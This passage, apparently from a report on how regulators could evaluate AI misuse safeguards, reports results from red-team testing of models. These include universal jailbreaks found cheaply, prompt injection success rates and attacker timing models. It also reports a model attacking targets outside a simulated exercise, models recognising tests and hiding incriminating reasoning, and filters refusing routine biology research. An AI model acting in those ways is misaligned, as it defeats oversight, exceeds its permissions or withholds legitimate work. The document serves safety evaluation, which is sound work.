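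The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's precursor programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Only 262 scored above one in a million for the probability of core damage. Of these, 26 scored above one in a thousand and three above one in ten, including the Browns Ferry fire. Staff still screen out most reports. In 2024 they set aside 141 of 165 operator reports at the first stage and analysed the other 24, according to Hunter (2025), *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*.

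The regulator can use these counts to set a goal that it could miss even in a year without a meltdown. In the late 1990s, its strategic plan allowed no more than one significant precursor a year (NRC, 1999). A goal of "no meltdowns" would have been met in almost every year, even if the plants were running badly.

An AI regulator could borrow much of this. The programme has always focused on risk across the whole industry rather than at single plants. Pooling reports of near misses across developers would help with AI too, because one developer may see too few serious ones to reveal a trend. For the filter, a useful precursor might be a complete and correct weapons protocol reaching a user who had no legitimate reason to ask for it. A trick that gets the model to tell rude jokes would count as a precursor only if it also worked on biology questions.

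The scoring would be harder to copy, because nuclear staff can map a failed pump onto accident sequences in a detailed model of the plant, but there is no accepted model for calculating the probability that a leaked protocol ends in an attack. Evaluators could rank events more crudely, by how many barriers were left. An answer that staff intercepted before the user saw it is less serious than one that reached a user who lacked only the materials. This ranking would rest on expert judgement, and the regulator should not present it as a calculated probability.

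### Harm that nobody sees

All these calculations assume that people notice incidents when they occur. If they notice only a share d of them, the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)

Suppose a monitor that catches 60% of planted breaches finds none in a million real tasks. If it catches real breaches at the same rate, the upper bound on the breach rate is five per million tasks, rather than the three it would be if the monitor caught every breach. If real breaches are harder to spot and the monitor catches only 10% of them, the bound is 30 per million.

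Poor detection can cancel the advantage of tracking precursors. In the Bayesian example, with ten lesser incidents a year, the regulator's 10% fell to 4.1%. If outsiders learn of only one in ten, they can expect to see one a year, and the figure falls only to 9.2%. A catastrophe is hard to miss, though investigators may not trace it to a particular model. But a dangerous answer may be known only to the user who received it, and that user has good reason not to report it.

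Delay also weakens the evidence. If an attacker needs at least six months to turn advice into a weapon, the first five weeks after release would be free of attacks whether or not the filter worked, so they would leave the 10% unchanged.

Even on public roads, where police and insurers are involved, many incidents go unrecorded. Waymo's data page cites an official estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo must report far smaller collisions than human drivers do, so a simple comparison would make human drivers look safer than they are. Its researchers therefore adjust the human injury figures upwards, but not the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments. Comparisons between AI developers have the same problem, because a developer that looks hard for incidents will report more of them than one that doesn't.

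As of 2026, the rules for reporting AI incidents are better suited to recording disasters than precursors. California's Senate Bill 53, as enacted in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. Most of the law's categories require actual harm, such as death or injury after someone steals a model's files or a developer loses control of a model. One category covers a precursor, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But if a user gets a working protocol past the biology filter and nobody is hurt, the developer does not clearly have to report it. An evaluator who relies on these reports could therefore miss many such cases.

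A developer's own checks can miss things too. In its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR noted some low-severity misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment, its check for unintended conduct, had not caught, and concluded that there might be more. Planting incidents without warning the developer, or having outside biologists check a random sample of traffic, can show the regulator how much the developer misses. If the sample contains a dangerous exchange missing from the developer's log, the regulator should stop treating the absence of logged incidents as evidence of safety until it knows how many other dangerous exchanges went unlogged.

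## Comparing results with and without the safeguard

To estimate how much harm the filter prevented, an evaluator has to compare results with and without it and keep everything else as similar as possible. The evaluator can run the same tests with the filter on and off, time experts who try to defeat it, randomly assign people to different versions of the model, or compare real traffic before and after a change.

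### The same tests, on and off

The easiest comparison runs the same test requests on a version of the model without the safeguard and on the version customers get. Graders mark all the answers without knowing which version produced them. Suppose the unprotected model gives usable weapons advice on 400 of 1,000 requests and the protected one does so on 20. The safeguard would have reduced the number of dangerous answers by 380, or 95%.

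Developers have often published results only with safeguards or only without them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that either set of results can mislead on its own. If a protected model gives no dangerous answers, its safeguards may be good, or it may lack the knowledge to produce such answers. The difference matters if someone steals the model's files and strips out the safeguards. A model with extensive dangerous knowledge and good safeguards may be fit for release through the company's own servers, but the company should not publish its files. If a model has little dangerous knowledge, it may be safe to release even with weak safeguards, but its developer needs better ones before the next, more capable model.

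The same team's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) illustrates the point with models that developers have since replaced. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used chemistry questions too harmless to trigger the safeguards as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75% of these questions correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with fewer than 15%.

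OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes a more recent case. OpenAI gave four models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted how often they did something harmful, such as making an unauthorised payment or leaking data. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions telling the model when to stop and ask the user for approval.

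| Model | Harmful outcomes without the policy | Harmful outcomes with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy cut harmful outcomes by more than half for the three older models but by only about 12% for Astra, which OpenAI had already trained to be more careful. An evaluator who measured the policy on Sol and assumed the same effect on Astra would have greatly overestimated its benefit there. The difference for Astra could also be due to chance unless OpenAI ran tens of thousands of tasks. Data leaks rose slightly with the policy on, from 4.3% to 4.5%.

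If the "unprotected" model still has some protection, the comparison makes both the danger and the safeguard's effect look smaller than they are. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time, so they may have to build a separate unprotected version. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some models as running "without guardrails" although they still refused requests.

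Overlapping safeguards also complicate the result. Suppose refusal training alone stops 90% of dangerous answers, a filter alone also stops 90%, and together they stop 95%. Switching the filter off would let through only another 5% of dangerous answers, so the filter would look nearly useless, even though it would matter a great deal if an attacker defeated the training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes developers testing safeguards separately to find weaknesses and together to see how the whole system behaves.

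Outsiders can make this comparison only if the developer lets them. In their 2025 review, Bowen and colleagues found that independent testers had mostly seen only protected models. OpenAI has since said that it gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, versions with some safeguards removed. It also said that it switched off particular protections while AISI tested the others.

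The main weakness of on-off testing is that it uses a fixed set of requests. A filter that blocks 95% of them may block a much smaller share once somebody starts looking for wording that gets through.

### Timing the attackers

A red team attacks a system so that its owner can fix the weaknesses. To test a model's safeguards, the team looks for a jailbreak, which is any technique that gets the model to answer requests the safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of these requests. An unprotected model needs no jailbreak, so the hours the team spends finding a jailbreak are a measure of how much work the safeguards add.

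AISI said in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. All of them would have failed a pass-or-fail test, but some took much more effort to break than others. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to defeat those of another model released six months later.

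Later results are similar. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

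Such a figure applies only to the subject tested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's red-team lead said that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. The regulator also cannot assume that a more capable model is better protected. AISI found almost no relationship between capability and resistance to attack, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in resistance. It attributes most of the difference to how much work developers put into their defences.

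Hours of expert effort are also hard to interpret:

- AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. Its testers may also have inside information that an ordinary attacker lacks.
- A jailbroken model's answer may be wrong, or too technical for a novice to use. AISI's measure doesn't capture either.
- One search is a small sample. If a team has the same chance of success in every hour and takes seven hours on average, it will still finish within the first hour about 13% of the time. Several teams working separately would give a better estimate.

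The effort put into automated attacks can be measured in processor time. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 hours of it to search for universal jailbreaks. An evaluator would still need to know what the search found and how soon.

### From hours to risk

Seven hours of work might deter a curious student but not someone willing to spend six months on an attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate risk from the effort an attack requires. Its hypothetical attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

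The developer first asks specialists to write a representative set of harmful requests. Each red-team member then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots the number of useful answers against the time spent. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give).

Banning accounts would keep interrupting this test, so the developer doesn't ban the testers. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban. The developer pays testers large sums if they succeed, and the testers hold no shares in the company, because shares would give them a reason to fail.

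Next, specialists estimate how many people attempt an attack each year (*a*), how much damage a successful one does (*D*), how long attackers persist before giving up, and how the chance of success grows with time. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how persistence varies among attackers. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates R for a world without the model and for a world with the protected model. The difference is the risk the protected model adds, known as its uplift.

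In the calculation, safeguards delay the attacker. If an attacker would reach a given stage in 30 days with an unprotected model, and getting past the safeguards takes another 60, they reach it after 90 days, and some people will have given up by then.

In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 attackers give up after one month, 300 after three and 100 after six, and the safeguards add two months to each attacker's work.

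| Attackers who give up after | Chance of success with no model | With an unprotected model | With a protected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (600 people) | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months (300 people) | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 6 months (100 people) | 0.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Expected successes | 0.8 | 6.6 | 1.8 |

The unprotected model adds 5.8 expected successes and the protected one adds 1.0, so the safeguards remove about 83% of the extra risk. Most of the remaining risk comes from the 100 most persistent people. A safeguard that adds only seven hours to an attacker's work would hardly change the result.

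Clymer and colleagues also used their model to simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With example figures, risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer that could repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. The one-month limit is arbitrary, and the argument does not work for harms that someone could cause within days or with a handful of requests.

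Clymer and colleagues describe the calculation as a toy model with very uncertain figures, and say that some of its assumptions are false. For example, it treats time as the only thing a model changes, and assumes that a fixed number of people attempt attacks each year. A developer can choose cautious assumptions, but evaluators who keep overstating the risk may end up "crying wolf". Many of the steps rely on expert judgement, such as whether the requests are representative and whether the estimates are cautious enough. The method makes those judgements explicit, so a reviewer can dispute them one at a time, but it doesn't replace them with measurements.

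### Randomised trials

Experts are a poor guide to what a novice can do, and novices vary widely in skill and persistence. A randomised trial deals with this variation by assigning people to groups by chance. To test the biology filter, an evaluator could recruit novices, give half of them the filtered model and half the unfiltered one, and set them a harmless laboratory task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. Graders who don't know who had which model would then compare the groups' work.

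A trial of AI assistance, which did not test a safeguard, shows how hard such comparisons are. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either AI models or the internet alone. Together, the tasks represented the work of producing a virus from genetic material. About 5.2% of the group with AI (four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it (five people).

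The models may still have helped. With about 76 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raises the success rate from 6.6% to about 22%. Detecting a doubling would take about 320 people per group, all of whom would need laboratory space, materials and supervision throughout the trial.

An easier task can give a clearer result. AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people using only the internet (95% range 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean a success rate of about 34% for the group using models. But many people who can write a feasible protocol may fail to carry it out.

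A trial of the filter would be even harder. The filter can remove only the help that the unfiltered model provides, so a trial too small to detect that help would also be too small to detect whether the filter removes it.

### Measuring real traffic

Recruited testers may not behave like real users, so an evaluator will also want data from ordinary use. The simplest method is to compare the rate of bad outcomes before and after a change. OpenAI did this for conversations with users who showed signs of distress. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. After updating the model with help from clinicians, it estimated that responses falling short of its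 standards had become 65 to 80% less common across several kinds of mental-health conversation.

These figures describe the model's answers and don't show that fewer users came to harm. The standard for a good answer is also uncertain, because clinicians who marked the same responses agreed only 71 to 77% of the time.

Rare outcomes require large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

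n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 2% to 1%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300

The evaluator needs about 2,300 cases from before the change and as many from after it. If each case must be a user who shows explicit signs of suicidal planning, and 0.15% of users do, a random search would have to cover about 1.5 million users in each period. Developers therefore use automated classifiers to find the relevant conversations. If a developer also updates its classifier between the two periods, the measured rate can change even though the model's behaviour has not.

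Grading errors further raise the number of cases needed. If graders miss a quarter of the bad responses and wrongly mark 1% of the good ones as bad, a real fall in the rate of bad responses from 2% to 1% would look like a fall from about 2.5% to 1.7%. Detecting it would take about 5,900 cases in each group.

A staged rollout helps separate the safeguard's effect from other changes. If a developer gives a stricter filter to a randomly chosen half of its accounts, and the share of dangerous answers falls from 2% to 1% in that half and from 2% to 1.6% in the other, the filter accounts for only 0.6 percentage points of the 1-point drop. The comparison is less reliable if users can see what the filter does and move to accounts that don't have it.

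OpenAI used another method to compare the conduct of two models before releasing the newer one. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, removed the last step of each conversation, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each produce a new one. Another program simulated the responses of outside tools. An automated monitor then checked for serious misconduct, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged 73 tasks for Sol (0.135%) and 34 for Astra (0.063%).

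Both models were given the same tasks, so a change in what staff asked for cannot explain the difference. The sample was also large enough, since the formula requires about 30,000 tasks per model for a difference of this size. But Astra differs from Sol in many ways, so the result can't isolate the effect of any one safety measure. OpenAI also cautions that tasks from its own staff differ from those of outside customers.

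### Models that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. In the same replay, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in the models' written reasoning in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the replay could overstate Astra's good behavior more than Sol's.

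OpenAI checked for this by leaving out every task in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but the check catches only suspicions that a model writes down. OpenAI also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

Awareness of being tested was much more common in other tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the first setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of misconduct it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's real tendencies in either direction.

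Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access. The explicit instruction seems to have had a large effect, but Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. It may have broken the rules partly because it thought nobody could be hurt. AISI could not yet say how much this influenced Astra's actions, and noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their permissions.

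How much test awareness distorts an on-off comparison depends on whether the model recognises the test equally often with and without the safeguard. If it does, some of the distortion may cancel out. If the safeguard makes the test easier to recognise, for example because its instructions appear only in tests, the evaluator may credit the safeguard with good behaviour that came from recognising the test. Replaying real tasks makes the model less likely to recognise the test, but it still can. When OpenAI had a model guess which of two runs was the original, the model picked Astra's replayed version 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

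### Defences that age

A safeguard's measured effect can quickly go out of date because attackers learn from one another. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated method of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Earlier estimates of the effort needed to jailbreak a system may be far too high once such a method appears.

Developers train models on known attacks, so an evaluator also needs attacks that the model has not seen. OpenAI therefore used prompts from an attacking program that was not used in Astra's training for half of its fixed jailbreak tests on the model. It also tested Astra against programs that adapted their attacks to the model's answers, and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt in a series.

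Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measured how often instructions hidden in a web page or file could redirect a model. With 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated a success rate of 8.5% against Astra with safeguards and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from competitions held in the first half of 2026, so the figures may not hold for later attacks.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that red teams keep attacking a model for as long as it is in use, with access to any jailbreaks that real attackers could find or buy. The regulator could then see from repeated measurements whether protection was improving or weakening. After each repair, the team should repeat old attacks to check that the repair works and try new ones to see whether it blocks more than a familiar phrase.

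### Attackers who go elsewhere

Even a filter that stops every attacker may prevent little harm if attackers can use another model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI compared four leading models under identical attacks. It estimated how much an attacker using its automated tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

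It cost $58 to find an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject tested, and $24 to find one that worked for cyber alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed for less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

These amounts are not market prices, and FAR.AI warns that passing its tests does not prove that a model is secure. FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort, and an expert could probably find many more weaknesses. The ranking is still informative because all four models faced the same attacks. A developer whose model costs $14,000 to defeat has done much more to protect it than one whose model costs $58, but an attacker who needs only one of them will probably choose the $58 model.

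The regulator should therefore estimate two things separately. The reduction in dangerous help from the developer's own model is a fair measure of that developer's work. The reduction in dangerous help from all available models is closer to what the public cares about, and it may be much smaller. To estimate this second reduction, an evaluator could let recruited testers use any model they can reach, and compare their final results with one developer's filter on and off. If the results are the same, the filter may have worked well on the developer's own model but made the public almost no safer.

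Displacement also depends on how soon open-weight models, whose developers publish the files, catch up with closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and cheaply remove its safeguards. In late 2025, AISI estimated that these models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If so, a filter on a closed model might keep a new ability from some attackers for only a few months. AISI still sees value in the delay because it gives governments and companies time to prepare.

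Removing dangerous material from the training data might protect open-weight models better, since a model can't provide information it never learned. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for models that deal with proteins and left their other abilities largely intact. But the protection did not necessarily last through further training, and anyone who downloads such a model can train it further.

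## Weighing results against costs

Even if the regulator can show that the filter makes an attacker's work harder, the vaccine researchers will want to know whether the protection is worth the hours they lose. The regulator needs an efficiency analysis to answer them.

If the $2 million filter keeps an estimated 500 people a year from getting usable weapons advice, it costs $4,000 per person stopped in a cost-effectiveness analysis. The regulator can compare that figure with another filter's, but can't tell from the figure alone whether stopping one person is worth $4,000.

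A cost-benefit analysis would answer that with the net benefit. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), the White House budget office's guidance to US agencies, defines this as benefits minus costs, with both expressed in money. The office went back to the 2003 edition in 2025. The regulator has no count of the attacks the filter prevented, so it can't put a value on them.

In a break-even analysis, the analyst takes a safety measure's cost and the size of the feared harm as given, then calculates how much the measure would have to reduce the probability of that harm for its benefit to equal its cost.

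### What a safeguard costs

Computing is the easiest cost to measure. Anthropic has published figures for successive versions of its constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on examples generated from written rules about what the model may discuss. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000. Anthropic's summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes that increase as not statistically significant.

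The newest figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper that compares four systems. The probe in the last row reads the model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra computation.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 18.71 | 0.073% |
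| One filter that reads question and answer together | 150 | 8.85 | 0.038% |
| Cascade: a cheap filter passes suspicious exchanges to a costly one | 27.8 | 8.78 | 0.036% |
| Probe, with a filter for suspicious exchanges | 3.5 | 5.05 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the last system adds about 1% to computing and that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the side-by-side comparison, the refusal rate falls by only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The two systems in between refused even less often.

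An average over all traffic can also hide a high refusal rate for a small group of users. If one query in 200 concerns biology and a filter refuses only biology queries, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% means that it refuses one biology query in ten. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine research tasks adapted from published studies. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of these tasks, mostly because the provider's filter blocked the task before the model had reasoned about it. Nearly all the combinations refused routine tasks more often than tasks with a concealed hazard. Some of the routine tasks did carry risk, and the lead authors work for biotechnology software firms that would probably benefit from fewer refusals.

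Refusing more prompts does not necessarily provide more protection. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. xAI's Grok 4.20 was best at telling risky prompts from harmless ones, though it ranked seventh in overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 did 65% worse on that measure than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the risky prompts.

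Safety measures can also delay a model's release, and a developer can sometimes choose between a longer delay and more refusals. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise filter would have held back the whole model by weeks or months. An update in August 2026 cut biology blocks by about 85% in the company's tests, but Anthropic said the model was still not usable for professional biology research. Blocked users get an answer from a less capable model, so they lose only the difference in value between the two answers.

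Staff time is fairly easy to record. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the last system in the table, and Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for Fable 5's filter.

Lost research is much harder to value. A refusal may delay a scientist by two minutes or end a project, and the log entry looks the same in both cases. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, states that its refusal tests do not measure what is lost when the model refuses legitimate biology requests.

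### The break-even calculation

Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million a year and the harm it is meant to prevent would cost $100 billion. The measure pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of that harm by

$50 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.0005

or 0.05 percentage points, which is one chance in 2,000. A fall from 0.30% to 0.25% would be just enough. The $50 million should include every cost, not only those with an invoice. If the measure also destroys research worth $150 million a year, the required fall is four times as large, at 0.2 points.

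Nobody has measured whether any safeguard achieves such a fall, and counting attacks could not show whether one does. By the sample-size formula used earlier for comparing real traffic, detecting a drop from 0.30% to 0.25% a year would take about 172,000 years with the safeguard and as many without it.

The regulator can turn to forecasts instead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With that same AI capability, it fell to 0.4% if developers protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material. If the harm in the example had those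 probabilities, the $50 million measure would need to provide only about 6% of that 0.85-percentage-point reduction.

The 0.85 points are the experts' guess about the combined effect of several measures, and they did not say how much one filter would contribute, so the test may be harder to pass than it sounds. The experts have also misjudged AI progress. Most expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but the institute found that an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025. Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak after seeing the results of a laboratory trial of AI help, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

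Other estimates are just as uncertain. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated that, without further precautions, AI that could coach people through laboratory work and attack planning would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. His 90% range for the second figure is 0.15% to 13%, more than 250 times as wide as the 0.05 percentage points at issue.

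The size of the harm is uncertain too. Righetti also arrives at $100 billion, but his figure is the expected extra loss per year, an average that includes the many years with no epidemic. His central estimate is that one epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. His figures imply a value of about $8 million per death, so one epidemic would cause a loss of roughly $21 trillion, and the break-even point would fall to about one chance in 400,000.

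With losses that large, almost any measure looks worth its cost when considered alone, but together the measures can't remove more risk than there is. If AI adds 0.85 percentage points to the yearly probability of a $100 billion harm, it adds $850 million to the expected yearly loss. Eliminating that added risk would justify at most 17 measures costing $50 million each.

Break-even analysis is more decisive when it counts against a measure. If the harm would cost $1 billion and nobody puts its yearly probability above 2%, a $50 million measure cannot pay for itself even by removing the risk entirely, because it would need to lower the probability by 5 percentage points. In other cases, supporters of a measure can at least use the analysis to see what they have to believe for the measure to be worth its cost.

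### The bias towards costs

Analysts tend to quantify the effects they can measure. *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses* (Harrington and Morgenstern, 2004) describes a survey of 48 analyses that US agencies prepared for proposed rules between 1996 and 1999. The agencies put a money value on costs in 90% of the analyses but on benefits in only 50%, and they gave a figure for net benefits in only 29%.

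An accountant can record the exact cost of the $50 million measure but not the number of attacks it prevented. A reader who counts that unknown number as zero will conclude that the measure lost $50 million and that the developer should remove it. By the same reasoning, the developer should remove even a perfect safeguard, because its accounts would also show a cost and no attacks.

The bias can also work in the opposite direction. The developer's accounts include the computing bill but not the work the vaccine researchers lost, so a developer that counts only its own expenses may keep a filter that is far too broad.

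Limited money and specialist time are a good reason to compare costs even when the harm is catastrophic, though some people would rather leave cost out in such cases. An engineer who spends a year on a filter that adds little is not fixing a worse weakness elsewhere. Suppose the $50 million filter lowers the yearly probability of an attack by 0.05 percentage points, while better screening of orders for genetic material would lower it by 0.04 points for $10 million. Someone who buys the filter first, without looking at cost, pays five times as much for slightly more protection. In practice, though, the comparison requires two unmeasured probabilities instead of one.

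### Choosing between two safeguards

The unmeasured probabilities matter much less when two safeguards do the same job. For example, two filters on the same model face the same attackers and could prevent the same damage. If red teams find them equally hard to defeat, the one with the lower total cost is more efficient, no matter how many attackers there are or how much damage they could do.

Cunningham and colleagues' table contains such a pair, a single filter and a two-stage cascade. Testers found serious weaknesses at almost the same rate in both, with two in 226,000 queries to the single filter and five in 569,000 queries to the cascade. The cascade needed 5.4 times less computing and refused slightly fewer real queries. On these figures, a developer should choose the cascade whatever the probability of an attack. Much of the saving in computing came from newer underlying models rather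 than the two-stage design, but this doesn't affect the choice.

The conclusion that the two systems are equally hard to defeat is only as reliable as the test behind it. Testers found two weaknesses in one system and five in the other, so the true rates could differ several-fold. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the testers' rewards between the two trials. On average, testers took less time to find weaknesses in the cascade.

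The decision on the probe system is closer, because it needs an eighth of the cascade's computing but refuses more queries. If the original 23.7% overhead is the right starting point, switching to the probe saves about 5.8% of the model's computing. For every 100,000 queries, the switch saves the computing needed to answer about 5,800 and adds 14 refusals. If both systems protect equally well, the switch is worthwhile unless the harm from an extra refusal outweighs the value of the computing needed to answer about 400 queries. At an assumed one cent per query, that is $4, or perhaps ten minutes of a researcher's time. This is also a break-even calculation, but the developer can estimate the missing figure, the harm from an extra refusal, by asking its users.

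### How forecasts for environmental rules turned out

Environmental regulators have estimated costs and benefits for decades, and researchers have since checked some of the estimates. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reviews nine case studies from Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute. The studies compare predicted and actual results for 34 outcomes across 24 regulations. A prediction counts as accurate if it came within about 25% of the later figure.

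| | Predicted too high | Accurate | Predicted too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Benefits or effectiveness | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Morgenstern sees a slight tendency to overestimate both, but considers the cases too few and varied for statistical conclusions. Nine of the ten cost overestimates come from two programmes, one that sets efficiency standards for household appliances and one that lends money to water-treatment plants. Some errors were very large. In 2013, the price of biofuel credits, which researchers used as an upper bound on the cost of a renewable-fuel rule, exceeded the official estimate by as much as 1,400%.

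Safeguard costs can change just as much. The computing overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23.7% to about 1% in roughly a year, so an evaluator who rejected them as too expensive in early 2025 would soon have had to reconsider.

Morgenstern calls a credible counterfactual "the most demanding aspect" of this work. The researchers built theirs from a comparison group, an established model, the market price of permits or credits, or the baseline from the original forecast. One study of a rule against *Salmonella* in eggs compared the strain that spreads through eggs with strains common in poultry but not in eggs. The results did not rule out the possibility that the rule had no effect. The water-treatment study compared plants that received loans with plants that had applied for one and been turned down, which required combining more than half a dozen data sources.

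Comparison groups can fail when a rule also changes the behaviour of firms it doesn't cover, which may happen if they compete with firms it does cover. For example, if a regulator compares a filtered model with a rival's unfiltered one, attackers may switch to the unfiltered model, making the filter look more effective than it is.

Several agencies also used an out-of-date baseline that missed reductions firms had already made, so they overestimated both what a rule would cost and what it would achieve. A regulator could make the same mistake by crediting the biology filter with blocking requests that the model would have refused anyway because of its training. Morgenstern recommends that agencies specify the comparison group, the data and the sample size when they issue a rule. For the filter, that would include testing which requests the model already refuses, shortly before the developer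 switches the filter on.

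## Carrying out an expert review

The regulator can ask outside experts to check the judgements that the earlier calculations depend on. It can also ask them about things that tests of the filter don't measure, such as whether staff followed the company's policy and whether the developer's written argument supports its conclusion.

The reviewers agree on a scope, choose a standard to judge against, obtain the evidence, test each claim, exchange drafts with the developer, and publish a verdict that states its limits.

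### Choosing the scope and the standard

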